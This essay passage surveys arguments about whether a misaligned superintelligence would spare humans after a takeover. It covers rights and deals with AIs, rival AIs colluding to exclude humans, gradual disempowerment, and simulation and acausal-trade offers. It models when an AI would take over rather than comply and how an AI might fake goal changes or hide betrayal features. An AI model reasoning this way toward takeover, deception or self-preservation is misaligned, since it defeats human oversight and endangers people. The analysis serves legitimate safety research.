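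The biggest difficulty is that a rule might protect only AIs. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the same supplement as the essay on promises, argues that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting that of humans, just as someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief. AIs may also be able to check each other's trustworthiness in ways that humans can't.

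The essay then imagines a city where mice legally own most of the property and make the big decisions by running across a board marked with options. The city's humans are supposed to obey. Nobody could say when or how this arrangement would end, but the essay predicts that the humans would eventually hold almost all the real power, because laws that give most of the wealth to those least able to defend it are unstable. Humans who owned most of a world full of superintelligences would be in the same position as the mice.

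Unlike mice, humans can understand a contract, notice a theft and complain about it. Their property might be more like that of a young child or someone with dementia. Capable adults usually respect such property even though the owner can't defend it, but they often care about the owner, and they know they may need the same protection in old age. An AI might likewise want a rule protecting the less capable if it expected newer AIs to overtake it. But a rule that protected only outdated AIs would protect it just as well, and would let the AIs divide humans' property among themselves.

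Property rights have sometimes been secure for one group and not for another. In the American South before the Civil War, slaveholders could rely on the courts to protect their property, while enslaved people had almost no legal right to own anything. The settlers who took Cherokee land traded it among themselves under ordinary property law. Assadi argues that breaking the treaties with the Cherokee was bad for the United States, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers and the wars against them became more costly. But this gave the United States a reason to keep its treaties only because those other tribes could still fight.

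The most complete dispossession he describes happened in nineteenth-century Tasmania, where the islanders had been isolated for about 12,000 years and shared no legal system with the European invaders. He concludes that AIs would be more likely to dispossess humans if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appeared suddenly. If many kinds of AI joined human companies and markets gradually, the line between AIs and humans would be less obvious. He thinks denying AIs rights would make that line more obvious by giving AIs a common grievance.

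Assadi adds that rights would give companies a commercial reason to work on alignment. An AI that earned its own wages would repay its training costs only if it wanted to, so companies would have to build AIs that wanted to. This might encourage useful research, but being willing to repay a company is much narrower than caring about humanity, and an AI could repay its debts just to avoid trouble while it was weak.

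### What early deals could achieve

Deals with weaker AIs are much easier to defend if both sides finish their part while humans still have leverage. An AI might look for security flaws in exchange for computing time, or reveal that its goals differ from those its makers intended. Humans could check the flaws, and sometimes the admission too. They would not have to trust the AI to keep a promise after it became a superintelligence.

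Rewarding compliance could also affect whether a weaker AI tried to take over. In Saklakov's model, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, the chance of shutdown is 1 percent in each period, and taking over would lose the AI the equivalent of 40 periods' reward beyond the current period's. The AI would take over, because 40 is below the threshold of 48.75. If humans increased its reward by about 18 percent for as long as it complied, it would do better to comply. If taking over would lose it only the current period's reward, they would have to nearly double its reward. Extra reward is therefore most useful while a takeover is still difficult.

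Humans' promises to an AI would have to be believable. At present, an AI that kept its side of a deal could not sue if its owner refused to pay, and the owner could delete it for asking to be paid. Contract rights would make such promises easier to believe, and so would a record of companies keeping small promises to AIs.

A weaker AI might share humans' worries about its successor. Salib has argued elsewhere that AIs with goals of their own would have reasons not to improve themselves rapidly. If an AI doesn't know how to pass on its goals, a more intelligent version might pursue something else, and the original would lose its future just as humans would. It could then gain from a deal to slow down, at least until it learned how to pass them on.

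Salib and Goldstein argue that, at worst, rights would delay a conflict that would otherwise happen at once, though they accept that the later conflict could be more dangerous. Delay is valuable if humans use the time to learn how to give AIs goals that include humans, or how to check what an AI would do with more power. If only the AIs become more capable in the meantime, humans will no longer be able to win a conflict they might have won earlier.

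## Would rival superintelligences restrain one another, and would that protect humans?

Humans may eventually be too weak to restrain a superintelligence, but another superintelligence would not be. This would help humans only if several superintelligences had similar power and the restraint they imposed on each other also protected humans, and they might protect only themselves.

### One superintelligence or several?

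Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a single agent, or a unified group, that no rival can check. An AI might become one by pulling ahead of the others. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the Go program AlphaGo was almost alone in its class when it appeared, and so was ChatGPT. Other companies had similar systems, but a small difference in ability can have large effects.

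Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.98 new ones on average, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about 130 after a hundred generations. If each produces 1.02, they grow to about 7,200. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that AIs will cross a similar threshold, as humans did and chimpanzees didn't, though they call this only their best guess.

Competitors soon caught up with AlphaGo and ChatGPT, because neither could do anything to stop them. A leading AI has to use its lead before rivals catch up, so a lot depends on how fast AI-run industry grows. If it doubled every year, a three-month lead would make the leader's industry 19 percent larger than its rival's. If it doubled every week, the same lead would make it about 8,000 times as large.

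Several superintelligences could also merge into one. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants thumbtacks are equally strong, and a war would destroy 40 percent of what they were fighting over. Each can expect 30 percent from fighting. If they hand everything to a jointly built successor that cares equally about paperclips and thumbtacks, each gets 50 percent.

Yudkowsky expects AIs to do something like this after reading each other's code, with each getting at least as much as it could have won in a fight. Humans could win nothing in a fight, so they would have no claim to a share. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the idea but gives reasons to doubt that it would go so smoothly. An AI's values may not exist as an explicit formula that another AI could read, and the AI may not be running the code it shows.

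*God Hates Singletons*, an essay in the magazine Palladium, argues that no singleton, or single ruler of the whole world, could last. It claims that minds and governments stay united only while they face outside resistance, and a singleton would face none. Its armies, industries and regions would start competing for space and resources. For example, an AI's data centres on the two American coasts might end up fighting each other.

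MIRI spent years trying to design an agent that would provably keep its goals and cooperate with its own copies, but did not succeed. The Palladium essay connects this failure with Gödel's theorems, which show that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

These arguments count more against a permanent singleton than against a dangerous one. Gödel's theorems rule out a certain kind of proof, but a mind could stay united very reliably without one. Copies of one AI would also have more in common than the departments of a government, whose staff have their own careers and families. And a singleton that fell apart after ten years could still do harm before then. Palladium does not say that the infighting would protect people, and it says the future may be "incompatible with natural humanity".

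Gans (2018) reaches a more comforting result in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. He models an economy without property rights, where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. People range in strength from 0 to 1, and an AI that wants paperclips starts at 0. The AI can spend resources to become stronger, then seize the resources of everyone it has overtaken.

For example, suppose everyone owns the same amount, 100 in total, and reaching strength *s* costs 40*s*². Each increase in strength brings in more than it costs, so the AI goes all the way to 1 and ends up with 60. If strength costs twice as much, the AI stops at 0.625, after robbing the weakest five-eighths of humanity.

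Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that only a specialist in gathering power can make it more powerful. Such a specialist would soon be stronger than its creator and would use everything it could seize to gather more power. The paperclip AI would get no paperclips, so it would never switch the specialist on. It faces the same control problem with the specialist that humans face with it. It would still create research AIs, which can't seize anything, and it would have to trade for its metal.

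The paperclip AI might try giving the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seized. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be sure its job was done and would keep gathering power in case it needed more. But he accepts that his result fails if an AI can grow stronger while keeping its original goals. This is a large concession, because buying more computers or making better plans doesn't obviously require a new agent with a different goal, and a superintelligence might learn how to build loyal specialists.

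Rivals make Gans's result even more fragile. Suppose the paperclip AI can expect a payoff of 10 if it holds back and nobody else gathers power, but 0 if a rival does. If it creates a specialist instead, there is a 5 percent chance that the specialist will stay loyal and win it 100, and otherwise it gets nothing. With no rivals, holding back is worth 10 and creating the specialist is worth 5, so the AI does better to hold back. If a rival is more than 50 percent likely to gather power anyway, holding back is worth less than 5, and the AI does better to create the specialist. Some people build superintelligence for much the same reason, since they think it is dangerous but expect a competitor to build it if they don't.

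### A peace that leaves humans out

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if there were several superintelligences and none could defeat the rest, they could keep the peace in ways that humans could not join. One AI could inspect another's mind to see whether it planned to steal, or redesign itself so that others could easily check its honesty. Two AIs could also oversee the building of a third that both trusted to represent them.

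Humans invited by an AI to take part in such a project could not propose a trustworthy design of their own or tell a fair design from a swindle. The AIs would also not need to judge each other by how they treated humans, since they could look for dishonesty directly.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs could exclude humans even without reading each other's minds. It replies to the proposal that humans should have misaligned AIs guard each other, since AIs with different goals would have no loyalty to each other. The essay imagines a member of a pre-industrial tribe whose land two hostile colonial powers both want. He offers each power help against the other in return for protection.

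But the two powers talk to each other far more often than to him, and they understand each other's hints. Each soon learns what he has offered the other and can offer more. They end up cheating him together, although they hate each other more than they hate him.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives the division of Africa as an example. European states negotiated among themselves over the continent and imposed borders that largely ignored the people who lived there. In 1884 and 1885, fourteen governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming African territory, with no African ruler present. By 1914, European states controlled about nine-tenths of the continent.

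These states were serious rivals. In 1898, British and French troops confronted each other at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and the two countries came close to war. The next year they agreed on a line between their territories. Each was strong enough to make the other hold back, but neither held back for the sake of the Sudanese.

Rivalry sometimes helped weaker countries. Ethiopia obtained rifles from several European powers, including Italy, and defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent partly because Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies, though it had to give up a lot of land. Neither case is very reassuring about superintelligence, because Ethiopian soldiers could use rifles as well as Italian soldiers could, and two AIs that wanted a buffer zone would not need anyone to live in it.

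A reader of the essay about the tribe objected that some of the AIs might be partly aligned and care somewhat about people. These AIs could form a natural alliance, as the democracies did in the Second World War, and the misaligned AIs might then form a weaker alliance against them. Yudkowsky and Soares also make an exception if one of the AIs already cares about humans. One such AI might be enough if it had a share of the Solar System, because it could trade a small part of that share for Earth.

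More AIs would make it more likely that at least one cared about humans. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of caring, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one of ten did. But companies train their AIs by similar methods on similar data, so the chances would probably not be independent. The AI that cared would also have to be one of the strong ones to protect humans.

### Who would be next?

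The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier version of Assadi's argument that AIs might leave humans' property alone for fear of being robbed next. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he asks why short people don't kill all the tall people tonight. He answers that it would be hard to organise, and that short people would know that blond people might be next. Hanson thinks a similar fear helps protect retirees from everyone else. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares humans in a world of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to, who have few skills to offer and mainly need a place that will respect their savings.

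*Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a commitment by everyone in a large group to side with whoever is under attack, and examines why such a system might be stable. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority, measured by power, and anyone they approach might report them. This protection doesn't depend on compassion or on the minority having any power of its own. But power among the rest has to be widely spread, since three agents as strong as everyone else combined could easily organise a robbery.

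Suppose humans own a fraction *h* of all wealth, and the AIs could seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already own. Each AI's wealth would be multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − *h*). But if an AI fears that the precedent adds a probability *q* that it will later lose everything in the same way, its expected wealth is multiplied by (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *h*). The seizure increases its expected wealth only if *q* is less than *h*.

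On this argument, humans would be safer owning a little than a lot. If they owned 90 percent of everything, the AI would do better to join the robbery unless the added risk was above 90 percent. If they owned a billionth, a risk of just over one in a billion would deter it.

AIs that expected newer ones to overtake them would have the most reason to support norms that protect the weak, because they could later need that protection themselves. But a norm that protected outdated AIs and not humans might serve them just as well if the line between humans and AIs were clear enough.

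Suppose the world contained old AIs hardly more capable than people, human minds running as software, and people with computers in their brains. Any line between those who could be robbed and those who were protected would have to run through the middle of this population, and those just above it would worry that it might move up. But if there were nothing between humans and minds thousands of times faster, an AI could help rob humans without expecting the robbery to spread. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* accepts this and, like Assadi, suggests that humans would be safer if the line were blurred and everyone lived under the same laws.

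Hanson also recommends integration, because well-integrated people would hear early of a plot against them and have friends who objected to it. But a government can divide people who had mixed freely. German Jews were prominent in business, medicine, law and the universities before 1933. The Nazi government classified people as Jewish mainly by their grandparents' religion, and many other Germans took part in the plunder that followed.

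The argument from precedent is also weaker if AIs can check each other's intentions. A robbery sets a frightening precedent because nobody knows who will want to repeat it. AIs that could check intentions could agree to rob only humans, which would bring *q* close to zero. If the checks are unreliable, the AIs' fear of being robbed next protects humans more, but the AIs are also more likely to fight each other.

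### Changing goals to get better deals

An AI that nobody trusts to keep a promise could change its goals so that it wants to keep the promise. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue that AIs would often have reason to do this, although the instrumental convergence thesis suggests that they would protect their goals from change. The change has to serve the AI's current goals, so it usually makes sense only if the AI depends on how others treat it and they can see at least some of its goals.

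They tell a story about an AI that wants to make paperclips and realises that its programmers may switch it off. It changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Later it splits the weight equally between paperclips, the programmers and humanity as a whole. By its original standard, these compromises are better than being switched off, because it can still make some paperclips. When it becomes strong enough to kill everyone, it no longer wants to.

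This kind of change could solve the problem with early promises, because the AI would still care about humans when it no longer needed them. But successfully faking the change, or hiding a program that would later reverse it, would serve the AI's old goals even better. Humans would have to detect such tricks in a mind they don't understand. Other AIs might be much better at detecting them, so they would be more likely than humans to benefit. A superintelligence already far stronger than everyone else would have no such reason to change its goals.

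Alliances can also leave an AI with goals it would originally have rejected. Suppose the paperclip AI allies with an AI that wants thumbtacks, and both now care equally about paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They may agree, because by their new goals the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips. The first AI now wants to destroy paperclips, after two changes that each seemed worthwhile when it made them. It could prevent this by making sure, during the first change, that it would never accept another that was worse by its original goals.

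Intense competition could eliminate nearly all of an AI's original goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström imagine many AIs with the same technology competing for the resources they need to survive, where falling slightly behind a rival is fatal. An AI that gave being a good ally 51 percent of the weight in its goals would attract more partners than one that gave it 50 percent, so each would have to outdo the others. Unless they could agree on a limit, the survivors would care about almost nothing except what helped them survive. Concern for humans would disappear, like a desire to make paperclips, unless it helped the AI survive.

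### When competition does the damage

Very small delays could decide the outcome of a war between AIs, which Christiano thinks is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says that moving a couple of days faster could give one AI a much larger share of the total resources.

If each side's industry doubled every week, a side with a two-day lead would have 22 percent more machines than its rival. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of combat in which each side's rate of loss is proportional to the size of the enemy force. In this model, if the machines were equally good and fought to the end, the larger force would destroy the smaller one and keep 57 percent of its own machines.

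Suppose two AIs each value human survival at 1, on a scale where controlling the whole future is worth 100. Each can race ahead or slow down to protect Earth. Humans survive only if both protect Earth. If only one does, the other controls the whole future.

| | AI B protects Earth | AI B races |
|---|---|---|
| AI A protects Earth | 51 each | A gets 0, B gets 100 |
| AI A races | A gets 100, B gets 0 | 50 each |

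This is another prisoner's dilemma. Both AIs race and humans die, even though both AIs would have preferred the outcome in which humans lived. Protecting Earth is an equilibrium only if each AI values human survival at 50 or more, which is half the value of the whole future. A lone AI facing a month's delay would need to value human survival at only about one 60-billionth of the whole future.

If each AI could check what the other was doing, they could agree to slow down together, and each would get 51 instead of 50. Being good at making agreements would therefore help AIs that cared slightly about humans to save them, but it would also help AIs that didn't care to divide up humans' property.

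Soares doubts that AIs would fight over resources for long, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, war would have less time to ruin Earth, but what happened to humans would depend on what the winner wanted.

Competition could also harm humans without a war. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people. About 60 percent of US national output goes to labour, a share that has changed little in over a century. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and run offices, and these people can refuse.

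As AIs become able to do this work, companies that keep humans in charge will lose business to those that don't, and states will face similar pressure from one another. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil-dependent states, whose rulers depend less on taxpayers and so have less reason to listen to them. No AI would need to plan a takeover, and each might do exactly what its owner asked.

Humans could lose nearly all their influence even if everyone respected their property, which is a problem for Hanson's hope that they could live as comfortable retirees. Suppose people own 20 percent of all wealth and AI businesses own the rest. People live off part of what their wealth earns, so it grows by 5 percent a year, while AI businesses reinvest everything and grow by 30 percent. After 20 years, people would be 2.7 times as rich but would own only about 0.35 percent of the total.

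Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. In the example, if land prices rose as fast as total wealth, people could afford less than 2 percent as much land as before. Hanson expects a vast, rich universe to leave room for humans, but resources in space would not necessarily make food or land on Earth affordable.

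Governments could tax AI businesses and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would shift the problem from the economy to the state, since people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people lose influence, notes that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. A slump or a revolt might interrupt it if people noticed what was happening early enough. But a country that slowed its AI businesses to protect its citizens could fall behind its rivals, so it might not dare to unless they slowed theirs too.

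## Could unseen observers or distant trading partners give it a reason to spare us?

A superintelligence that had defeated everyone on Earth might still have to consider agents it couldn't see. Other civilisations might exist too far away to reach, or its world might be a simulation that somebody was watching. Most proposals for using such agents to protect humans rely on acausal trade, in which parties who cannot interact cooperate by each reasoning about what the other would do.

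Parties like these can't exchange goods or punish each other for cheating. Whether they could have any reason to cooperate depends on how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice.

### Copies and rocks

Suppose the two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma play only once, and the second is an exact copy of the first. As before, each gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both inform, while a lone informer gets 5 and the other gets 0.

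Under causal decision theory, the first suspect compares what each action would cause. The suspect can't affect the copy's choice, and informing gives the higher payoff whatever the copy chooses, so the suspect informs. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1.

Logical decision theory is a family of theories that treat a choice as the result of a calculation that may run in more than one place. The copy runs the same calculation as the first suspect, so both reach the same result. The only possible outcomes are 3 each and 1 each, so the suspect stays silent.

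Silence can be the better choice even if the second suspect isn't an exact copy of the first. If the second makes the same choice as the first with probability *q*, whichever choice that is, silence is worth 3*q* and informing is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*). Silence is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

If a rock marked "cooperate" replaces the copy, it counts as a suspect who always stays silent. Informing brings 5 and silence brings 3, so an agent that follows logical decision theory informs. Soares uses this example to argue that a sophisticated decision theory would not make a superintelligence considerate. Such an agent cooperates only when cooperating gets it more of what it wants, and it gains nothing by being kind to a rock.

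Soares allows for an exception. Suppose the agent can't choose its opponents. Some are rocks, which always stay silent, and the rest stay silent only with agents that would stay silent even with a rock. An agent that is kind to rocks gets 3 from every opponent, while one that exploits them gets 5 from each rock and 1 from everyone else. If a tenth of its opponents are rocks, the exploiter averages 1.4. It does better than the kind agent only if rocks make up more than half. Soares doubts that a superintelligence would meet many agents that punished it for exploiting rocks, or that they could offer enough to change its behaviour.

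He thinks humans who release an AI without understanding it are like the rock. Suppose they guess there is a 50 percent chance it will give them half the universe, and decide that an expected quarter is better than they would get from the next AI. They would make the same guess about a treacherous AI and release it too. The AI can work this out later, so it has no reason to give them a share.

As with early promises, humans can't read an AI's mind well enough to release only one that would keep its side of the bargain. An AI could even hide a feature that made it cooperate with anyone able to find it. Other superintelligences would find the feature and could trust the AI, but it would betray humans because they would miss it. Soares adds that people who could read an AI's mind well enough to bargain safely could probably build one that shared their values, so they wouldn't need the bargain.

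### Threatening an AI with a simulation

Even if humans can't read the AI's mind, they might make it doubt where it is. The philosopher Adam Elga discussed a similar case in 2004. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth when he learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, in identical surroundings, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil can't tell whether he is the duplicate. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Rolf Nelson noted Elga's discomfort in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a post on his blog about using the same idea on AIs.

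Nelson suggested that people publicly promise that, if they ever built a friendly AI, they would ask it to simulate the dangerous AIs they might have built instead. A simulated AI that tried to destroy humanity would be switched off, and one that spared humanity would be allowed to pursue its goal. A real dangerous AI that had read the promise could not be sure it was outside the simulation.

In a mathematical version, Nelson supposed that an AI would get a payoff of 1 for taking over without regard for people and 0.999 for taking over but leaving them reasonably free. If the simulators would give it nothing for harming people, it would do better to spare them whenever it thought there was more than a 0.1 percent chance that it was in such a simulation.

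The idea builds on Bostrom's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), which argues that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, almost none that can run them choose to, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom later discussed controlling an AI through its doubts about whether it is in a simulation, which he called anthropic capture. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* addresses the argument to the AI and adds that there might be many levels of simulation, so an AI that escaped from one could still be inside another.

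Nelson listed several ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its makers might have programmed it to assume its world was real. Its goal might also refer only to things outside any simulation.

Another difficulty is that the plan is partly a threat. An agent known to give in to threats will attract more of them, so it may do better by refusing them all. Soares expects a superintelligence to refuse. People who would punish simulated AIs only to make a real one comply could then predict that the punishment wouldn't work, so they would have no reason to carry it out.

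### Ten planets for one

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) replaces the threat with an offer. Suppose humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values and settles much of the universe. It could simulate many societies about to build advanced AI. If a misaligned AI took over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators would watch what it did.

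To earn a reward, the AI would have to prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival but otherwise leave people unharmed. It would also have to change its own code so that it would let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and do this before it was intelligent enough to find out whether its world was real. The simulators would then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harmed people or began testing whether it was in a simulation would get at best a computer to run on.

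Soares argues that an AI could easily see through any simulation humans can build today, because the real world contains far more computing power than humans could imitate. Matolcsi agrees but thinks a civilisation spanning galaxies could do much better, if necessary by letting life evolve on real planets under a sky of artificial stars.

Suppose the AI wants as many paperclips as possible, so ten planets are worth ten times as much to it as one. Let *p* be the probability that it is in a simulation of this kind. If it spares Earth, it gains ten planets with probability *p* and loses one with probability 1 − *p*. Sparing Earth is better if 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so *p* must be above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

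In the discussion below Matolcsi's essay, Soares argues that running more simulations to raise *p* shouldn't influence an AI that cares about the number of paperclips in the real universe and not about its own experiences. The real AI and its simulated counterparts can't tell which they are, so they all make the same choice. The AI therefore compares how many planets that choice loses where humanity failed with how many it gains where humanity succeeded. A thousand simulations that yield ten planets each are worth the same to this AI as one that yields ten thousand.

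If the total payment is ten planets, the threshold is still 1/11, but it now applies to the chance that humanity succeeds. Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that reasons as Soares expects. He would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over might follow causal decision theory or reason from where it was most likely to be.

The reward has to come from civilisations that succeeded without the AI's help. Soares considers a plan in which humans ask the AI for half the universe, use it to run simulations, and give back 1 percent of the universe. The AI would end up with 51 percent if it accepted, but 100 percent if it refused. Matolcsi avoids this problem by asking for much less than he offers, and by offering planets the AI would never otherwise have had.

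### If success is too rare

Soares's most serious objection is that there may be almost no successful civilisations to offer a superintelligence anything in return for sparing us. Believing that humanity has a 20 percent chance of success doesn't imply that it succeeds in 20 percent of possible worlds. A person might be 50 percent sure that the trillionth digit of pi is even, although the digit is the same in every world. Similarly, building a safe superintelligence might be either within humanity's abilities or far beyond them, and we may not know which.

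He expresses this using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which history keeps splitting into branches. Suppose a doomed civilisation could have succeeded only if 75 independent coin flips had all gone its way. The successful branches would then have a combined weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³. If the civilisation had 10²¹ stars in each of those branches and gave them all to the AI, the offer would be worth about a fortieth of one star.

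The trade can work even if success is rare, but a successful humanity has to offer more as success becomes rarer. The offer also has to make up for more than the loss of one planet if sparing humans delays the AI's expansion into space. On the earlier estimates, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe and a year's delay one part in 5 billion. Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at up to one part in 100 million if expanding alien civilisations are competing for the same space. The table shows the smallest share of its own universe that a successful humanity would have to offer to make up for each loss.

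| How often humanity succeeds | A month's delay | A year's delay | A year's delay with alien competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One time in ten | 1 part in 7 billion | 1 part in 560 million | 1 part in 11 million |
| One time in a million | 1 part in 60,000 | 1 part in 5,000 | 1 part in 100 |
| One time in a billion | 1 part in 60 | 1 part in 5 | More than everything it has |

Matolcsi argues that the relevant successes could include civilisations that split from ours 200 years ago, as long as they were similar enough to ours to think of the same offer. Chance events could easily have given them different scientists and politicians since then.

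A commenter makes a similar point about Soares himself. If his work reduces the risk of disaster by even one in ten billion, then a chance event at his conception changed the odds by that much, and the weight of the successful branches since then would be far greater than 2⁻⁷⁵. The calculation gives only a lower limit, but if humanity succeeded one time in ten billion, it would have to give up a sixth of its universe to make up for a month's delay.

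Soares replies that he didn't mean 2⁻⁷⁵ as an estimate of humanity's chances from today. It is roughly the chance below which survivors could no longer trade for even one star, and he thinks the chances are well below that for people who already see the AI's factories coming towards them. He agrees that success would be much more common among branches that split off 50 years ago. But those branches would contain different people, who might care less about us and would have many more doomed civilisations to rescue.

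Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, suggests in the same discussion that civilisations could insure each other. Suppose three alien species each have an independent 50 percent chance of losing control to an AI. Before knowing its fate, each decides that if it keeps control, it will give resources to the AIs that defeated the others in exchange for sparing them. A species would then die only if all three failed, so its chance of extinction would fall from 50 percent to 12.5 percent.

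Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a visible tumour who wants to join an insurance pool. Civilisations that could see they were more competent than us would prefer to insure each other. Failures might also be closely correlated, because if the problem is too hard for us, it may be too hard for anyone like us.

Greenblatt answers that the smoker should have joined at age ten, and all the civilisations in his example decide while they are still uncertain about their own competence. He expects that more than 0.1 percent of civilisations in a position like ours would succeed even if the problem were hard. At that rate, one part in 60 million of each survivor's universe would make up for a month's delay.

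This argument requires successful civilisations to contribute to the insurance even after they learn that they don't need it, though they never have to communicate or make an explicit agreement. An agent that follows logical decision theory might contribute if it judged the decision from its original position of uncertainty. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to keep judging the decision that way after learning that the insurance isn't needed.

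### Too many possible customers

Even a rich and willing civilisation would have to know what to offer the AI. Misaligned AIs might want paperclips, gold obelisks or things nobody has thought of. Soares objects that survivors would struggle to work out what had killed people in another world, and that there would be far too many possible AIs to pay.

In the simulation version, successful civilisations could observe what each simulated AI wanted and reward it accordingly. Matolcsi argues that the number of possible goals doesn't matter in the purely acausal version either. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely goals, and each successful civilisation picks one at random and rewards an AI with that goal. Paperclip-making AIs would appear in a thousandth of the worlds where humanity failed, and be rewarded in a thousandth of the worlds where it succeeded. What they give up and what they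 gain shrink by the same factor, so the trade is as attractive as before.

This works only if civilisations can pick goals in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Soares at first argued that they could not. They might invent countless plausible AIs, but nearly all would belong to histories that never happened, so the AIs that really existed would receive almost nothing.

Soares later told Matolcsi that this argument was wrong. Trying to agree on the terms of a bet had forced them to state their positions more precisely. Soares accepted that a powerful civilisation could wait until a species in its own territory was about to release a misaligned AI, and use that AI as its sample. Other AIs would have reason to accept the offer as long as they couldn't tell their situation from that AI's.

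Soares still thinks the simulation is an unnecessary complication. A civilisation that finds a misaligned AI could introduce itself and offer to buy the AI's creators, instead of hiding and waiting to see how the AI treats them. An AI that expected to meet such buyers would have reason to keep its creators, or at least detailed scans of their brains. He therefore prefers to describe the hope as being sold to aliens.

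Such a sale would be an ordinary exchange between parties who eventually met, so unlike acausal trade, it wouldn't require an unusual decision theory. But the AI could kill everyone and store the scans, which would take far fewer resources than keeping Earth habitable. The buyers might revive people out of kindness or want them for some other purpose. Soares expects the result would more likely be strange than pleasant.

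### Would anyone really pay?

People who had survived the arrival of superintelligence would no longer fear it, and they might not want to give away planets to rescue people in other worlds. Soares thinks one large flourishing universe could be worth more than two small ones, so the survivors might prefer to keep everything for themselves.

Matolcsi replies that only a few people would have to disagree. If eight billion people shared the reachable universe equally, 80 of them would own one part in 100 million of it. He says he would give up part of his own share. He wrote the essay partly so that a future AI could read it and see that some humans meant to make the offer.

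A commenter doubts that people today can bind their future selves, and compares such a promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comics when he grows up. Matolcsi thinks a rich adult would usually honour that vow if it took only one hundred-millionth of his money. This answer is reasonable if the payment is tiny, but much weaker in the lower rows of the table, where survivors would have to give up a sixtieth or a fifth of everything they had.

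Other agents might make competing offers. A misaligned AI that had conquered its own universe could simulate younger AIs and reward those that ignored humans. If it wanted staples, it might promise two planets of paperclips to any AI that made one planet of staples. Matolcsi expects humans to outbid it for Earth because they care about Earth in particular and would give up ten planets to save it. An AI that wanted as many staples as possible would never give up two planets to gain one.

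This argument requires the AI to think of humanity's descendants as likely simulators. Soares asks why simulators would reward kindness to humans rather than skill at making paperclips. Another reader points out that by similar reasoning people should already be nicer to crows, in case a civilisation descended from crows is watching. Matolcsi answers that humans alive now might remember their fear of AI and act on it later, while crows never planned for the possibility that primates would win. He accepts that an AI could still become so unsure who was watching that it did what it already wanted to do.

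During or just after its takeover, the AI would have to decide whether to spare people, but it might not yet be good at predicting distant civilisations. Greenblatt points out that sparing people would also be most burdensome at this stage. A more advanced AI could reason about the offer much better, but by then it might have killed everyone. An AI that recognised this might keep people alive until it had thought the offer through, especially if doing so used few resources.

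A superintelligence might also reject the argument altogether. Matolcsi imagines an AI that refuses to give up a planet it can see for a reward from simulators it has never met. Many people who are good at getting what they want would refuse too.

### What the planets would buy

If the trade worked, it would mostly secure survival. Matolcsi would give ten planets to an AI that left people alone, and fewer if it killed some of them while taking over. He would still give two if it permanently left only a small free population, or if it killed everyone's body but ran their minds as software. If either option required the AI to give up one planet, it would accept the offer of two if it thought the chance that it was in a simulation was above one in three.

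The offer would do little to prevent killing during the takeover itself. If a violent attack raised the AI's chance of winning 10²¹ stars by one part in a trillion, the attack would be worth a billion stars to it, so it wouldn't hold back to protect a reward of ten planets. Also, an AI that especially wanted to control people might want something that no decent civilisation would sell it.

Humans might get more from an AI whose goal needed few resources, such as one that wanted only to survive. Matolcsi suggests that simulators could guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values and protected the old AI. The simulators would give it a 50 percent chance of survival if it spared people but kept power, and at most 25 percent if it harmed them unnecessarily.

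If the AI thought there was a 10 percent chance it was in such a simulation, handing over power there instead of merely sparing people would add five percentage points to its overall chance of survival. Handing over power would then be the better choice as long as it lowered the AI's chance of survival in the real world by less than about 5.6 percentage points.

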